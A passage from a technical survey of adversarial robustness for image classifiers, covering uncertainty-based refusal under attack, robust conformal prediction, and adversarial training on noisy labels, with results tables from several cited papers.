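With ten classes and $d = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.55, so the system's decision cannot change on any image whose entropy was further than that from the threshold. This holds only if $d$ stays small, which training does not guarantee for a new image.

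The objective penalizes any difference between the model's outputs on an attacked image and on the unaltered one. Unlike the objective of Stutz and colleagues, it has no term that raises the uncertainty of an attacked image. If an attack changes the answer despite this penalty, high uncertainty would have to arise as a side effect, which Sournac and colleagues expect.

On CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10, averaged over the augmentations, the evidential method had an accuracy of 71.84% on unaltered and attacked images combined and an AUGRC of 6.52. The best of the six existing methods, TRADES-AWP, had 70.29% and 7.68. It adds adversarial weight perturbation to TRADES, shifting the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss before computing each update. The evidential method also beat IKL-AT under an L2 limit (an AUGRC of 2.49 compared with 3.56) and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.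 It did worse than IKL-AT on CIFAR-100 with the simplest augmentation, with an AUGRC of 18.02 compared with 17.52. Each epoch took about as long as with IKL-AT.

A more practical measure is the share of attacked images a system can answer while keeping its error rate at 5%. With the AugMix augmentation, which blends several altered copies of each image, TRADES-AWP could answer 26% of the images under AutoAttack, IKL-AT 23% and TRADES-EMFF 18%. With the same accuracy but a perfect ranking of images by uncertainty, IKL-AT could have answered nearly 60%. Sournac and colleagues report that the evidential method substantially raised the share of images that could be answered.

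### Where the gain comes from

They also removed or replaced parts of the method, using AugMix throughout. The table gives averages over unaltered images and AutoAttack, with two existing methods for comparison:

| Version | Accuracy | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Full evidential method | 71.51 | 6.67 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy attack | 71.26 | 6.38 |
| Cross-entropy in place of the evidence loss | 69.56 | 7.88 |
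| Comparing concentrations without the logarithm | 67.32 | 10.26 |
| Comparing expected probabilities | 64.64 | 10.43 |
| No weight perturbation | 68.46 | 8.21 |
| Plain adversarial training | 67.78 | 7.93 |
| IKL-AT | 69.11 | 8.46 |

When neither uses weight perturbation, the evidential method has a worse AUGRC than plain adversarial training. The drop in robust accuracy under AutoAttack, from 56.2% to 50.0%, explains most of this. Weight perturbation cannot be the whole explanation for the evidential method's gain, because adding it to plain adversarial training with AugMix worsened AUGRC to 8.41. The gain therefore seems to need both weight perturbation and the evidence loss.

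The attack on the evidence contributed little. Replacing it with a standard cross-entropy attack lowered accuracy by only 0.25 points and improved (lowered) AUGRC. This weakens the idea that the network learns reliable uncertainty by training against attacks on that uncertainty, though the comparison covers only one augmentation.

The choice of test attack matters more. AutoAttack ignores the uncertainty score, and when all its attacks fail, its standard code returns the original image. The model's right answers therefore come mostly from unaltered images, and its wrong answers mostly from altered images that may have only just crossed the decision boundary. These two groups are easy to tell apart, which probably explains why AUROC could be higher under attack than without one in the comparison of IKL-AT and plain adversarial training.

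PGD alters every image, and every method's AUGRC was worse under 100 steps of PGD than under AutoAttack, although accuracy was higher. With Cutout augmentation, which blanks out part of each image, the evidential method's AUGRC was 10.42 under AutoAttack and 13.14 under PGD. At its accuracy of around 60% under PGD, an AUGRC of 13.14 implies an AUROC of roughly 0.79, compared with 0.96 under AutoAttack.

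The evidential method's lead also shrinks under PGD. In one test, Sournac and colleagues gave every method the same refusal score, the entropy of the prediction. On images attacked with PGD, the evidential method had a slightly better AUGRC, at 13.14 with Cutout and 13.16 with AugMix, compared with 13.41 and 13.28 for TRADES-AWP. Nearly all of its remaining advantage came from unaltered images, where it scored 2.85 and 3.00, compared with 3.57 and 3.90 for TRADES-AWP. Better refusals on unaltered images are useful, but they don't show that the uncertainty holds under attack.

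PGD does not target the uncertainty score. An adaptive test would use something like the attack of Stutz and colleagues, which raises the probability of the most likely wrong class, or PGD+, which first changes the answer and then lowers the entropy. The benchmark includes neither, so the AUGRC of 6.52 only measures performance against an attacker who does not know that the system can refuse.

### Attacks that make CLIP more confident

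The need for a defence is clearest in large pretrained models. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, classifies an image by comparing it with a sentence for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog". It can therefore recognise classes for which it had no labelled examples. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) attacked it on 16 datasets with changes of at most 1/255 per pixel value. Accuracy collapsed, and on most of the datasets the entropy of the predictions fell. PGD, the C&W attack and AutoAttack all had this effect, although none of them targets uncertainty. A system that refuses the most uncertain inputs would have refused many unaltered images before the attacked ones, as Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs classifier would have.

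Lu and colleagues' repair also uses a Dirichlet distribution. CLIP measures the similarity $s_k$ between an image and the sentence for class $k$ on a scale from −1 to 1, and they turn this into a concentration:

$$\alpha_k = \exp\!\left(\frac{s_k + 1}{0.07}\right).$$

They then fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on attacked images from Tiny-ImageNet. The loss is the cross-entropy on the attacked image plus $\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha^{\text{adv}})\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\big)$, which pulls the Dirichlet distribution of the attacked image towards that of the unaltered one. KL divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the two distributions lowered the average accuracy on unaltered images from 54.2% to 36.7%.

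Fine-tuning with the Dirichlet term raised average accuracy under AutoAttack over the 16 datasets to 30.6%. The original CLIP's accuracy is 0.5% in two of the tables and 5.6% in another, but the gain is large either way. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy alone reached 28.7%, so the Dirichlet term added little robustness. Its main benefit was on unaltered images, where accuracy was 54.2% with the term and 43.8% without it. The original CLIP had 64.5% on these images, so fine-tuning with the term still lowered accuracy by about ten points.

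Entropy no longer fell under attack. At a limit of 2/255, the calibration error under AutoAttack was also lower than for the competing methods, and the uncertainty scores identified errors better. The method did badly on two specialised datasets. On satellite photographs, accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.3%, compared with 11.4% for cross-entropy alone, and on tissue slides it was 29.5%, compared with 46.8%. Drawing the attacked output towards the unaltered one helps only if the unaltered output is good, and Lu and colleagues attribute these results to CLIP's already poor performance on such images.

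### Prediction sets under attack

Conformal prediction builds sets of possible answers and needs no special training. Suppose the sets must contain the right class 90% of the time, and 1,000 correctly labelled images were kept out of training. Each of these images gets a score of 1 minus the probability the network gives its true class, and the 901st smallest score is the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.8, the set for a new image contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2. A system can answer when the set contains a single class and refuse otherwise.

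The 90% guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but it requires the new images to come from the same source as the 1,000, so that a new score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. An attack violates this condition because it alters the new images but not the 1,000. If PGD pushes the probability of "ship" below 0.2 on most pictures of ships, most of their sets will not contain "ship", and the true coverage can fall far below 90%. Sournac and colleagues note that this problem has led researchers to develop robust variants.

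The basic fix is to calculate the most that an attack within the limit could raise the true class's score, and add that amount to the cutoff. If an attack can lower the true class's probability by at most 0.15, the cutoff rises from 0.8 to 0.95, and the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.05. The 90% guarantee then holds for attacked images too. But the 0.15 has to be a proven bound, because PGD may not find the largest possible drop.

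The repair makes the prediction sets larger. For example, an unaltered image might have probabilities of 0.7 for ship, 0.12 for plane, 0.08 for truck and 0.1 spread over the rest. The repair expands its set from only "ship" to three classes, so the system refuses an image that nobody has attacked. Less robust networks need a larger correction. For an ordinary network, an attacker can often lower the probability of the true class from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the repaired sets would contain almost every class.

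## Training when labels are wrong and inputs will be attacked

In adversarial training, geometry-aware weighting gives an image almost the largest possible weight if a single PGD step changes the network's prediction, on the assumption that its label is right. Zhu and colleagues trained networks adversarially on partly wrong labels and found that such images are often mislabelled, so they propose replacing the labels. Someone with noisy data therefore cannot apply both methods to these images.

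The weighting rule would give wrong labels more influence on training. Suppose 20 of 100 images have wrong labels and the network disagrees with all 20 labels before any attack, so their step count is 0. Suppose also that 40 of the correctly labelled images have counts of 3 or less and the other 40 withstand all ten steps. The rule then gives a weight close to 1 to the 60 images with low counts and a weight close to 0 to the other 40, so the wrong labels carry about a third of the total weight instead of a fifth.

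### The step count as a sign of a wrong label

Zhu and colleagues attribute the low counts to the correctly labelled images around a mislabelled one. Suppose that a ship labelled "truck" lies among correctly labelled ships. Ordinary training can create a small island around it where the network predicts "truck". Adversarial training teaches the network to predict "ship" throughout the neighbourhood of each correctly labelled ship, which leaves little room for the island. Zhu and colleagues illustrated this with 23 points in a plane, two of them mislabelled. Ordinary training produced an island around each mislabelled point. Under adversarial training, the islands shrank as the number of PGD steps rose from one to four, and disappeared at four steps.

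The effect also appears on CIFAR-10. At the usual attack limit, the neighbourhoods of different images there probably do not overlap, so the effect would have to come from the network extending what it learns about one image to similar ones. With 20% and 40% symmetric label noise, Zhu and colleagues sampled 100 points around each mislabelled image and measured the entropy of the predictions. After epoch 60, the entropy fell quickly in ordinary training but stayed high in adversarial training. By epoch 100, the ordinary network had memorized the wrong labels, while the adversarially trained one still fitted far fewer of them.

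If the network has not memorized an image's wrong label, its prediction either already differs from that label or will differ after a small perturbation, so the step count is low. Zhu and colleagues compared the step count with the loss, the usual criterion for selecting examples. With 40% pair noise, the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled images overlapped heavily, but the step counts still separated the two groups. Their paper shows this in plots and does not report precision or recall, so it is hard to say how the step count would compare with confident learning or the average margin.

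Unusual images with correct labels also often have low counts. When Zhu and colleagues displayed planes and deer with counts of 0, 2, 3 and 10, the images with high counts were typical and easy to recognise, and those with low counts were odd or mislabelled. One deer with a count of 2 stood against a confusing background. During adversarial training, their method therefore replaces a label with the network's own prediction only if the count is below one threshold and the loss is above another. The deer keeps its label as long as its loss is small. But if the network confidently mistakes the deer for a horse, the loss is high too, and the method wrongly relabels it as a horse.

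Zhu and colleagues wanted a network that could annotate new images that an attacker might have altered. With 20% symmetric label noise, relabelling produced a network that labelled attacked images more accurately than one given plain adversarial training on the same data. An ordinary classifier trained on correct labels did better when none of the new images had been altered, but its accuracy fell sharply once more than about a fifth of them had been attacked.

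### A law of adversarial risk

*A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) proves that, whatever the training method, a classifier that fits noisy labels exactly must be vulnerable to attack once the training set is large enough. The paper measures vulnerability by adversarial risk, the probability that an input has some point within distance $\rho$ where the classifier's answer differs from the input's true class.

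Their theorem covers two classes and labels that flip at random with probability $\tau$. Choose any bounded region $C$ of the input space, and let $\mu(C)$ be the share of the data that falls in it. Let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover the region. If the training set has at least

$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\tau}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial risk of at least $\mu(C)/4$. For example, suppose that 1,000 balls cover all the data, 10% of the labels are wrong and $\delta$ is 0.05. With about 850,000 training examples, an attacker could then fool any such classifier on at least a quarter of inputs, whatever its architecture.

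The proof shows that most inputs have a mislabeled example nearby. At least half of the data in the region belongs to one of the two classes, say ships. We cover the ships with $N$ balls and discard every ball that contains less than $1/(2N)$ of them. The discarded balls together contain less than half of the ships, so the remaining balls contain at least half.

Now take one of the remaining balls. A random training ship falls in it with a probability of at least $1/(2N)$ and has a wrong label with probability $\tau$. The training set contains at least about $\mu(C)m/4$ ships, so the chance that the ball contains no mislabelled one is at most

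$$\Big(1-\frac{\tau}{2N}\Big)^{\mu(C)m/4} \le \exp\Big(-\frac{\tau\,\mu(C)\,m}{8N}\Big).$$

With $m$ as large as the theorem requires, this probability is at most $\delta/(2N)$, so with high probability every remaining ball contains a mislabelled ship. The classifier fits every label, so it gives the wrong answer at each of these ships. Two points in the same ball are at most $\rho$ apart, so an attacker can move any other ship in the ball onto the mislabelled one. At least half of the ships are vulnerable in this way, and ships make up at least half of the data in the region, which gives the quarter in the theorem.

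An earlier theorem by Sanyal and colleagues, which Paleka and Sanyal restate, relied on much stronger assumptions: the data had to be concentrated in balls that each held a minimum share of it and contained a single class. Nobody knows whether real image datasets contain such balls. The new proof doesn't have to assume they exist, because discarding the sparse balls always leaves enough dense ones.

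Paleka and Sanyal also compared random label errors with those of a saboteur, who can put wrong labels where they endanger the most inputs. They found that random errors at the same rate cause at least half as much adversarial risk when the attack limit is twice as large and the training set is larger by roughly a logarithmic factor.

### Why the theorem does not explain real networks

The required number of examples is impossibly large for images. A handwritten digit has 784 pixels. At a limit of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the balls are cubes with sides of 0.2, and covering all possible images takes $5^{784}$ of them, or about $10^{548}$. Paleka and Sanyal's rough estimate is $10^{784}$ examples. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the number of cubes is about $10^{4600}$. Yet Sanyal and colleagues found in experiments that label noise made networks clearly less robust with only 50,000 training digits.

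Real images fill only a small part of the space, so fewer balls might be enough. Paleka and Sanyal checked whether this could explain the gap. If images varied in only $k$ independent ways, the number of balls would grow as $(1/\rho)^k$, and an attack limit four times as large would produce the same adversarial error with $1/4^k$ as many wrong labels. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial error was 80% both with 70% noise at a limit of 0.001 and with 10% noise at a limit of 0.004. That gives $4^k = 7$, or $k \approx 1.4$. Photographs clearly vary in more than one or two ways, so this does not explain the gap.

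A better proof cannot remove the difficulty without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal constructed a case, with points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, where some classifier fits exponentially many noisy labels and is still robust. It is wrong only at the mislabelled training points, which are so far apart that an attacker can almost never reach one. Such a classifier exists in theory, but gradient descent is unlikely to find it.

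Paleka and Sanyal's explanation is therefore that real networks change their answers over a larger region than they need to when they fit a wrong label. In a two-dimensional example, all the data lie on a horizontal line. One kind of classifier fits a mislabelled point by changing its answer at that point alone. Another changes its answer in a T-shaped region, which is narrow on the line and wide just above it. The two give the same answers on the line except at the mislabelled point, so they have the same ordinary test accuracy. But an attacker can fool the second by moving any nearby point slightly upwards into the wide part of the region. A few wrong labels, in a training set whose size is proportional to $1/\tau$, then make a constant share of the data vulnerable. The T-shaped region is an illustration. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture, but do not prove, that networks with one hidden layer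 need only a moderate number of examples to become vulnerable.

The mechanism is easier to see in linear regression. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies a model that predicts $x^\top\hat\theta$ from an input $x$. An attacker who moves $x$ by a distance $\alpha$ in the direction of $\hat\theta$ changes the prediction by $\alpha\|\hat\theta\|$, so long weight vectors are easy to exploit. Fitting random errors in the labels requires extra weight along many minor directions of the data. The contributions of these weights to the prediction nearly cancel on an ordinary input, but an attacker can make them add up.

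Hao and Zhang proved that, under conditions on the data and the amount of noise, the ordinary error of a model that fits every label goes to zero as the dataset grows, while its adversarial error grows without limit. If the labels contain no noise, the fitted weights are a projection of the true weights and so cannot be longer, which keeps the model robust. Ridge regression penalises long weight vectors, but under a further condition, no penalty strength makes both errors small at once. Hao and Zhang obtained similar results for two-layer networks that change so little during training that they behave almost linearly.

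### Human errors do less harm

Random label flips seem to overstate how much human labelling mistakes harm robustness. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 networks on the human relabellings of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 until they fitted every label. With a majority vote among three annotators, about 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. They then repeated the training with random errors at the same rates. On both datasets, PGD fooled the network trained on random errors more often than the one trained on human errors. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. These networks had no adversarial training, so the comparison can only be informative at small attack limits, where such networks still have some robustness to lose.

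The likely reason is that people mislabel unusual pictures. Paleka and Sanyal used a memorization score, which measures how much worse a network does on an image when it has not trained on it. The images that people had mislabelled scored higher on average, which suggests that few images resemble them. A wrong label on an unusual picture endangers far fewer other inputs than a wrong label on a typical one. They proved this for a simple distribution in which half of the data falls into a few common groups and half into many rare ones. Random errors across both halves make every classifier that fits them vulnerable. If the same number of errors falls only on the rare half, some classifier can fit them all and remain almost entirely robust.

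People tend to mislabel images that would have low step counts even with correct labels, so a low count is weaker evidence of a human error than of a randomly flipped label. Zhu and colleagues tested only synthetic label noise.

### Whether adversarial training resists wrong labels

Zhu and colleagues concluded that adversarial training is itself a remedy for label noise. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images fell late in ordinary training, and fell further at higher noise rates, but they saw no obvious fall in adversarial training. On handwritten digits, adversarial training on noisy labels did about as well as training on correct ones. They acknowledge that the wrong labels still did some damage on CIFAR-10.

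Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Nrat*, 2024) found much more damage when they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with symmetric label noise. Between its best and last epochs, plain adversarial training lost only half a point of clean accuracy with correct labels, but clean accuracy fell from 81.8% to 76.9% with 20% noise and from 77.3% to 69.2% with 40% noise. Robust accuracy also fell, so they call the pattern "double overfitting". The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at the best and last epochs. NRAT is their own method.

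| Method | Correct labels, best / last | 20% noise, best / last | 40% noise, best / last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.4 / 41.8 | 46.0 / 29.2 | 44.4 / 26.7 |
| TRADES | 54.8 / 54.8 | 54.7 / 38.0 | 45.7 / 24.5 |
| TRADES with a noise-tolerant loss | 46.4 / 48.5 | 54.9 / 49.4 | 47.0 / 44.1 |
| NRAT | 46.3 / 47.3 | 55.4 / 48.7 | 49.0 / 47.2 |

The two groups disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Zhu and colleagues compared adversarial training with ordinary training, which fits all the wrong labels by the end and is harmed far more. Chen and colleagues compared the last epoch with the best one and focused mainly on robust accuracy, which fell by about 17 points at both noise rates. A five-point fall in clean accuracy may look small on a plot that also shows ordinary training.

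The training schedules differed too. Zhu and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and cut the learning rate at epochs 30 and 60. Chen and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, broadly following Rice and colleagues, whose first cut comes at epoch 100. Their network had about 100 epochs after the first cut, when networks memorize most, compared with 70 for Zhu and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also started from a learning rate as low as 0.01 in some runs, because training on noisy labels tended to collapse at the usual 0.1. Neither group ran the other's schedule, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed. Adversarial training may delay the memorization of wrong labels without preventing it, which would be consistent with both sets of results. Zhu and colleagues' curves suggest this, since the adversarially trained network's accuracy on wrong labels rose slowly during training.

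The training loss also seems to matter. With 40% label noise, the clean accuracy of TRADES fell by 15.6 points after its best epoch, compared with 8.0 for plain adversarial training. TRADES applies its cross-entropy loss to unaltered images, which also lets it memorize completely random labels.

Early stopping removes most of the damage to robustness. At the best epoch, 40% label noise lowered plain adversarial training's accuracy under AutoAttack by only 3 points, but lowered its clean accuracy by 9. Chen and colleagues evaluated their networks on correctly labelled test images, so someone with noisy data needs a held-out set with checked labels to find the best epoch.

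They also report results for MART, which treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones. Its best accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 42.9% with correct labels to 34.5% with 40% label noise. Chen and colleagues argue that when labels are wrong, many apparent misclassifications are correct answers, so MART treats them wrongly.

Like the human errors, noise that confuses similar classes did less harm than symmetric noise. When Chen and colleagues swapped 40% of labels between pairs such as cats and dogs, plain adversarial training ended at 35.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 26.7% with symmetric noise. Zhu and colleagues also found that adversarial training fitted fewer wrong labels under pair noise than under symmetric noise. In ordinary training, by contrast, confusions between similar classes are usually harder to handle than symmetric noise.

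### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

NRAT changes the loss and leaves the labels alone. It builds on a condition that makes a loss tolerant of symmetric noise. Suppose that for every prediction, the losses for all $K$ possible labels add up to the same constant, $G$. If a share $\tau$ of the labels is wrong, the expected loss on an example with true class $y$ is

$$(1-\tau)L_y + \frac{\tau}{K-1}\,(G - L_y) = \Big(1-\frac{\tau K}{K-1}\Big)L_y + \text{constant}.$$

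With ten classes and 40% noise, the factor in front of $L_y$ is 0.56. The noise scales the loss down and adds a constant, so the best classifier stays the same as long as the factor is positive. For ten classes, that means a noise rate below 90%. Cross-entropy does not meet the condition because its sum over all labels depends on the prediction.

Chen and colleagues replace the cross-entropy in TRADES with the sum of two losses that do meet it:

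$$\text{NCE} = \frac{-\log p_y}{-\sum_k \log p_k}, \qquad \text{RCE} = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k.$$

NCE is the cross-entropy divided by its sum over all labels, so it never exceeds 1. RCE is the cross-entropy with the prediction $p$ and the one-hot label $q$ swapped. The logarithm of 0 is infinite, so the trainer substitutes a fixed number such as −4, and RCE becomes $4(1-p_y)$. If the probability of the given label falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, cross-entropy rises from 4.6 to 9.2, but RCE rises only from 3.96 to 4.00. A wrong label therefore has a limited effect when the network gives it a very low probability. NRAT also replaces the KL divergence between the predictions for the unaltered and attacked images with the average of the divergences in both directions.

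At the last epoch, NRAT had 48.7% accuracy under AutoAttack with 20% label noise and 47.2% with 40%, far above plain TRADES. Most of the gain comes from the noise-tolerant loss, since TRADES with that loss and its usual divergence reached 49.4% and 44.1%. NRAT is less robust than TRADES when trained on the original labels, where its best result was 46.3%, compared with 54.8% for TRADES. It also helps less when the label errors are realistic. With 40% of labels swapped between similar classes, it ended at 37.4%, less than two points above plain adversarial training. Chen and colleagues had predicted this weakness, because the proof for such noise requires a classifier with almost no errors, and robust accuracy is far from perfect.

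Some of the figures are hard to believe. NRAT scored 46.3% under AutoAttack with correct labels and 55.4% with 20% of them wrong, although its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 57% in both cases. Adding adversarial weight perturbation raised NRAT to 60.7% with 40% label noise. No network on the RobustBench leaderboard trained without added data does that well, even with correct labels and a much larger architecture. In another test, plain adversarial training with the new loss had a clean accuracy below 30% and a robust accuracy above 60%. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy in a proper test, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. The rows for plain adversarial training look normal, so the decline with label noise is probably real, but somebody should rerun the attacks before relying on NRAT's advantage.

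Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, aim to handle both problems with one loss and no adversarial training. They replace cross-entropy with a member of a family of divergences that statisticians use to limit the influence of outliers. In its simplest version, with a setting $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$\sum_k p_k^{1+\beta} - \frac{1+\beta}{\beta}\,p_y^{\beta} + \text{constant}.$$

Only the second term involves the label. Its gradient with respect to the logits is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $(1+\beta)p_y^\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, this factor is 1.42 when the network gives the label a probability of 0.9, and 0.15 when the probability is 0.01. Labels with low predicted probability therefore lose most of their influence, including correct labels on hard images.

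For uniform label noise, Jana and Ghosh proved a limit on the extra loss that the noise can cause. With ten classes, 20% noise and $\beta = 0.5$, the limit is 0.38, for a loss that ranges over 3 units. It rises steeply as the noise rate approaches 90%. Their theory about altered inputs is much weaker as a defence, because it covers how far the trained weights would move if a tiny share of the *training* inputs were strange, while an attacker who alters test images leaves the weights unchanged. They report better resistance to attacks on three image datasets, but defences without adversarial training have often failed against stronger attacks, so the loss needs an adaptive test before anyone relies on it.

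### Flipping labels on purpose

Flipping some labels on purpose can also make adversarial training work better. *NoiLIn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) flips a randomly chosen set of labels, trains adversarially on the result for one epoch, then draws a new set for the next. In the main experiment, the share of flipped labels starts at 5% and is multiplied by 1.1 whenever robust accuracy on held-out images begins to decline, up to a maximum of 60%.

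Before settling on this, they tested flipped labels separately in the attack and in the weight update. Flipping labels only for the attack raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. An attack on a ship labelled "truck" lowers the probability of "truck", so it tends to push the image further into the ship region and hardly challenges the network. Flipping labels only for the update reduced robust overfitting. Using the same flipped label for both worked about as well or slightly better.

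| Network and method | Clean accuracy, best / last | AutoAttack accuracy, best / last |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain adversarial training | 82.0 / 84.8 | 48.1 / 43.3 |
| ResNet-18, label smoothing | 82.8 / 85.2 | 48.6 / 43.4 |
| ResNet-18, NoiLIn | 83.0 / 83.9 | 48.7 / 47.9 |
| WRN-32-10, plain adversarial training | 87.0 / 87.1 | 51.1 / 45.3 |
| WRN-32-10, temporal ensembling | 85.8 / 86.3 | 52.2 / 50.3 |
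| WRN-32-10, NoiLIn | 85.9 / 86.4 | 52.5 / 50.6 |

The gain is about five points at the last epoch but only 0.7 to 1.4 points at the best epoch, so NoiLIn mostly does what early stopping would do. It performs about as well as temporal ensembling without storing past predictions. Combined with TRADES-AWP on a slightly larger network, it added 2.2 points of clean accuracy and left robustness about the same.

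This does not contradict the theory about wrong labels, which concerns classifiers that *fit* them. A network can memorize a wrong label that stays the same for 120 epochs. But when labels are redrawn every epoch with a flip rate of 20%, an image has its correct label in about 96 of those epochs and each of the nine others in only two or three, so no wrong label appears often enough to memorize. The network cannot fit all the labels in every epoch, so it never meets the main condition of Paleka and Sanyal's theorem.

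Averaged over epochs, the flips amount to a soft label, with 80% of the probability on the given class and the rest spread evenly. Ordinary label smoothing also trains on soft labels, but it hardly reduced robust overfitting in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Even a version that increased the smoothing on the same schedule as the flips ended at 45.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.9% for NoiLIn. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so for a given attacked image, smoothing and flipping have the same average gradient. The advantage must come from the randomness or from its effect on the attacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels that change during training make the data more varied, but acknowledge that they cannot fully explain the benefit.

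NoiLIn also helped when the labels were already noisy. On CIFAR-10 with up to 50% symmetric noise, it beat plain adversarial training at every noise rate tested. With 20% of the labels wrong and another 20% flipped in each epoch, about 36% are wrong at any one time, but the original errors appear less consistently, so they are harder to memorize. The schedule depends on a held-out set with correct labels, which someone has to check by hand when the labels are noisy.

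### Cleaning labels before adversarial training

The most direct way to combine the two defences is to apply them one after the other. *DINA* (Chuang, Huang and Li, 2025) does this for a spam filter for an online gaming service's chat. Advertisers evade the filter by, for example, splitting a Chinese character into two others that together look like it. The training labels are also unreliable, which Chuang and colleagues attribute to annotators who feared that the system would replace them.

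Their method has four stages. They first train several weak classifiers on different parts of the 394,681 messages. They then combine the classifiers' answers into new labels, using a technique that estimates how far to trust each annotator. Next, they train the main model with DivideMix. Finally, they train the model adversarially on about 200,000 messages altered by BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to replace words with others that fit the context. Two trusted experts labelled 1,000 test messages, half of them spam. The baseline is the same kind of language model trained on the noisy labels.

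| Test messages | Baseline | DINA |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.5 | 90.3 |
| Random replacements | 80.2 | 90.1 |
| BERT-Attack | 79.8 | 86.2 |

DINA is clearly more accurate than the baseline, but cleaner labels may explain most of the gain. It scored 6.8 points higher on unaltered messages and 6.4 points higher under BERT-Attack. The attack lowered DINA's accuracy by 4.1 points and the baseline's by 3.7, so the adversarial stage did not make the model less sensitive to the attack it had trained on. That stage may have helped against random replacements, which barely lowered DINA's accuracy. Chuang and colleagues do not report results under attack for the model before this last stage, so its effect can't be separated from that of the cleaner labels.

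### An order of work

It is probably best to deal with wrong labels before adversarial training, because adversarial training uses each label twice, first to direct the attack and then to update the weights. An ordinary network is better for finding wrong labels than an adversarially trained one. Its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images is around 95%, compared with about 85% for a typical adversarially trained network, so its predictions contradict fewer correct labels. Training it several times for cross-validation also takes much less computation than one adversarial run on the same architecture.

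People should then review the flagged images, because neither the loss nor the step count distinguishes a wrong label from an unusual picture. If the audit flags 5,000 of 50,000 images, an expert who spends 67 seconds on each, as in the ImageNet review by Northcutt and colleagues, will need about 93 hours. If that is too long, it makes sense to start with the images for which the network most confidently predicts a different label, and to give ambiguous images a soft label. The reviewers should also check a random sample of the unflagged images to estimate how many errors remain, and about a thousand images to create a held-out set with reliable labels.

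The next step is adversarial training with soft labels and early stopping on that held-out set. Giving extra weight to images with low step counts is risky unless people have checked their labels. The counts are still worth recording, because images that remain at 0 when the learning rate first drops are good candidates for a second review. If the sample suggests that more than a few percent of the labels are still wrong, NoiLIn and a noise-tolerant loss are both worth comparing with plain adversarial training. The comparison should use the held-out set, because NRAT did worse than TRADES when the labels were right.

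The final tests should measure clean accuracy (on unaltered images) and robust accuracy (under AutoAttack) at both the best and the last epoch. A late fall in robust accuracy may be robust overfitting, but a clear fall in clean accuracy is a stronger sign of wrong labels. If the system will refuse uncertain inputs, refusal should be tested separately, using an attack that also lowers the uncertainty score. Training on noisy labels can leave a classifier accurate but unable to tell its own errors from unfamiliar inputs, which the accuracy tests would not detect.
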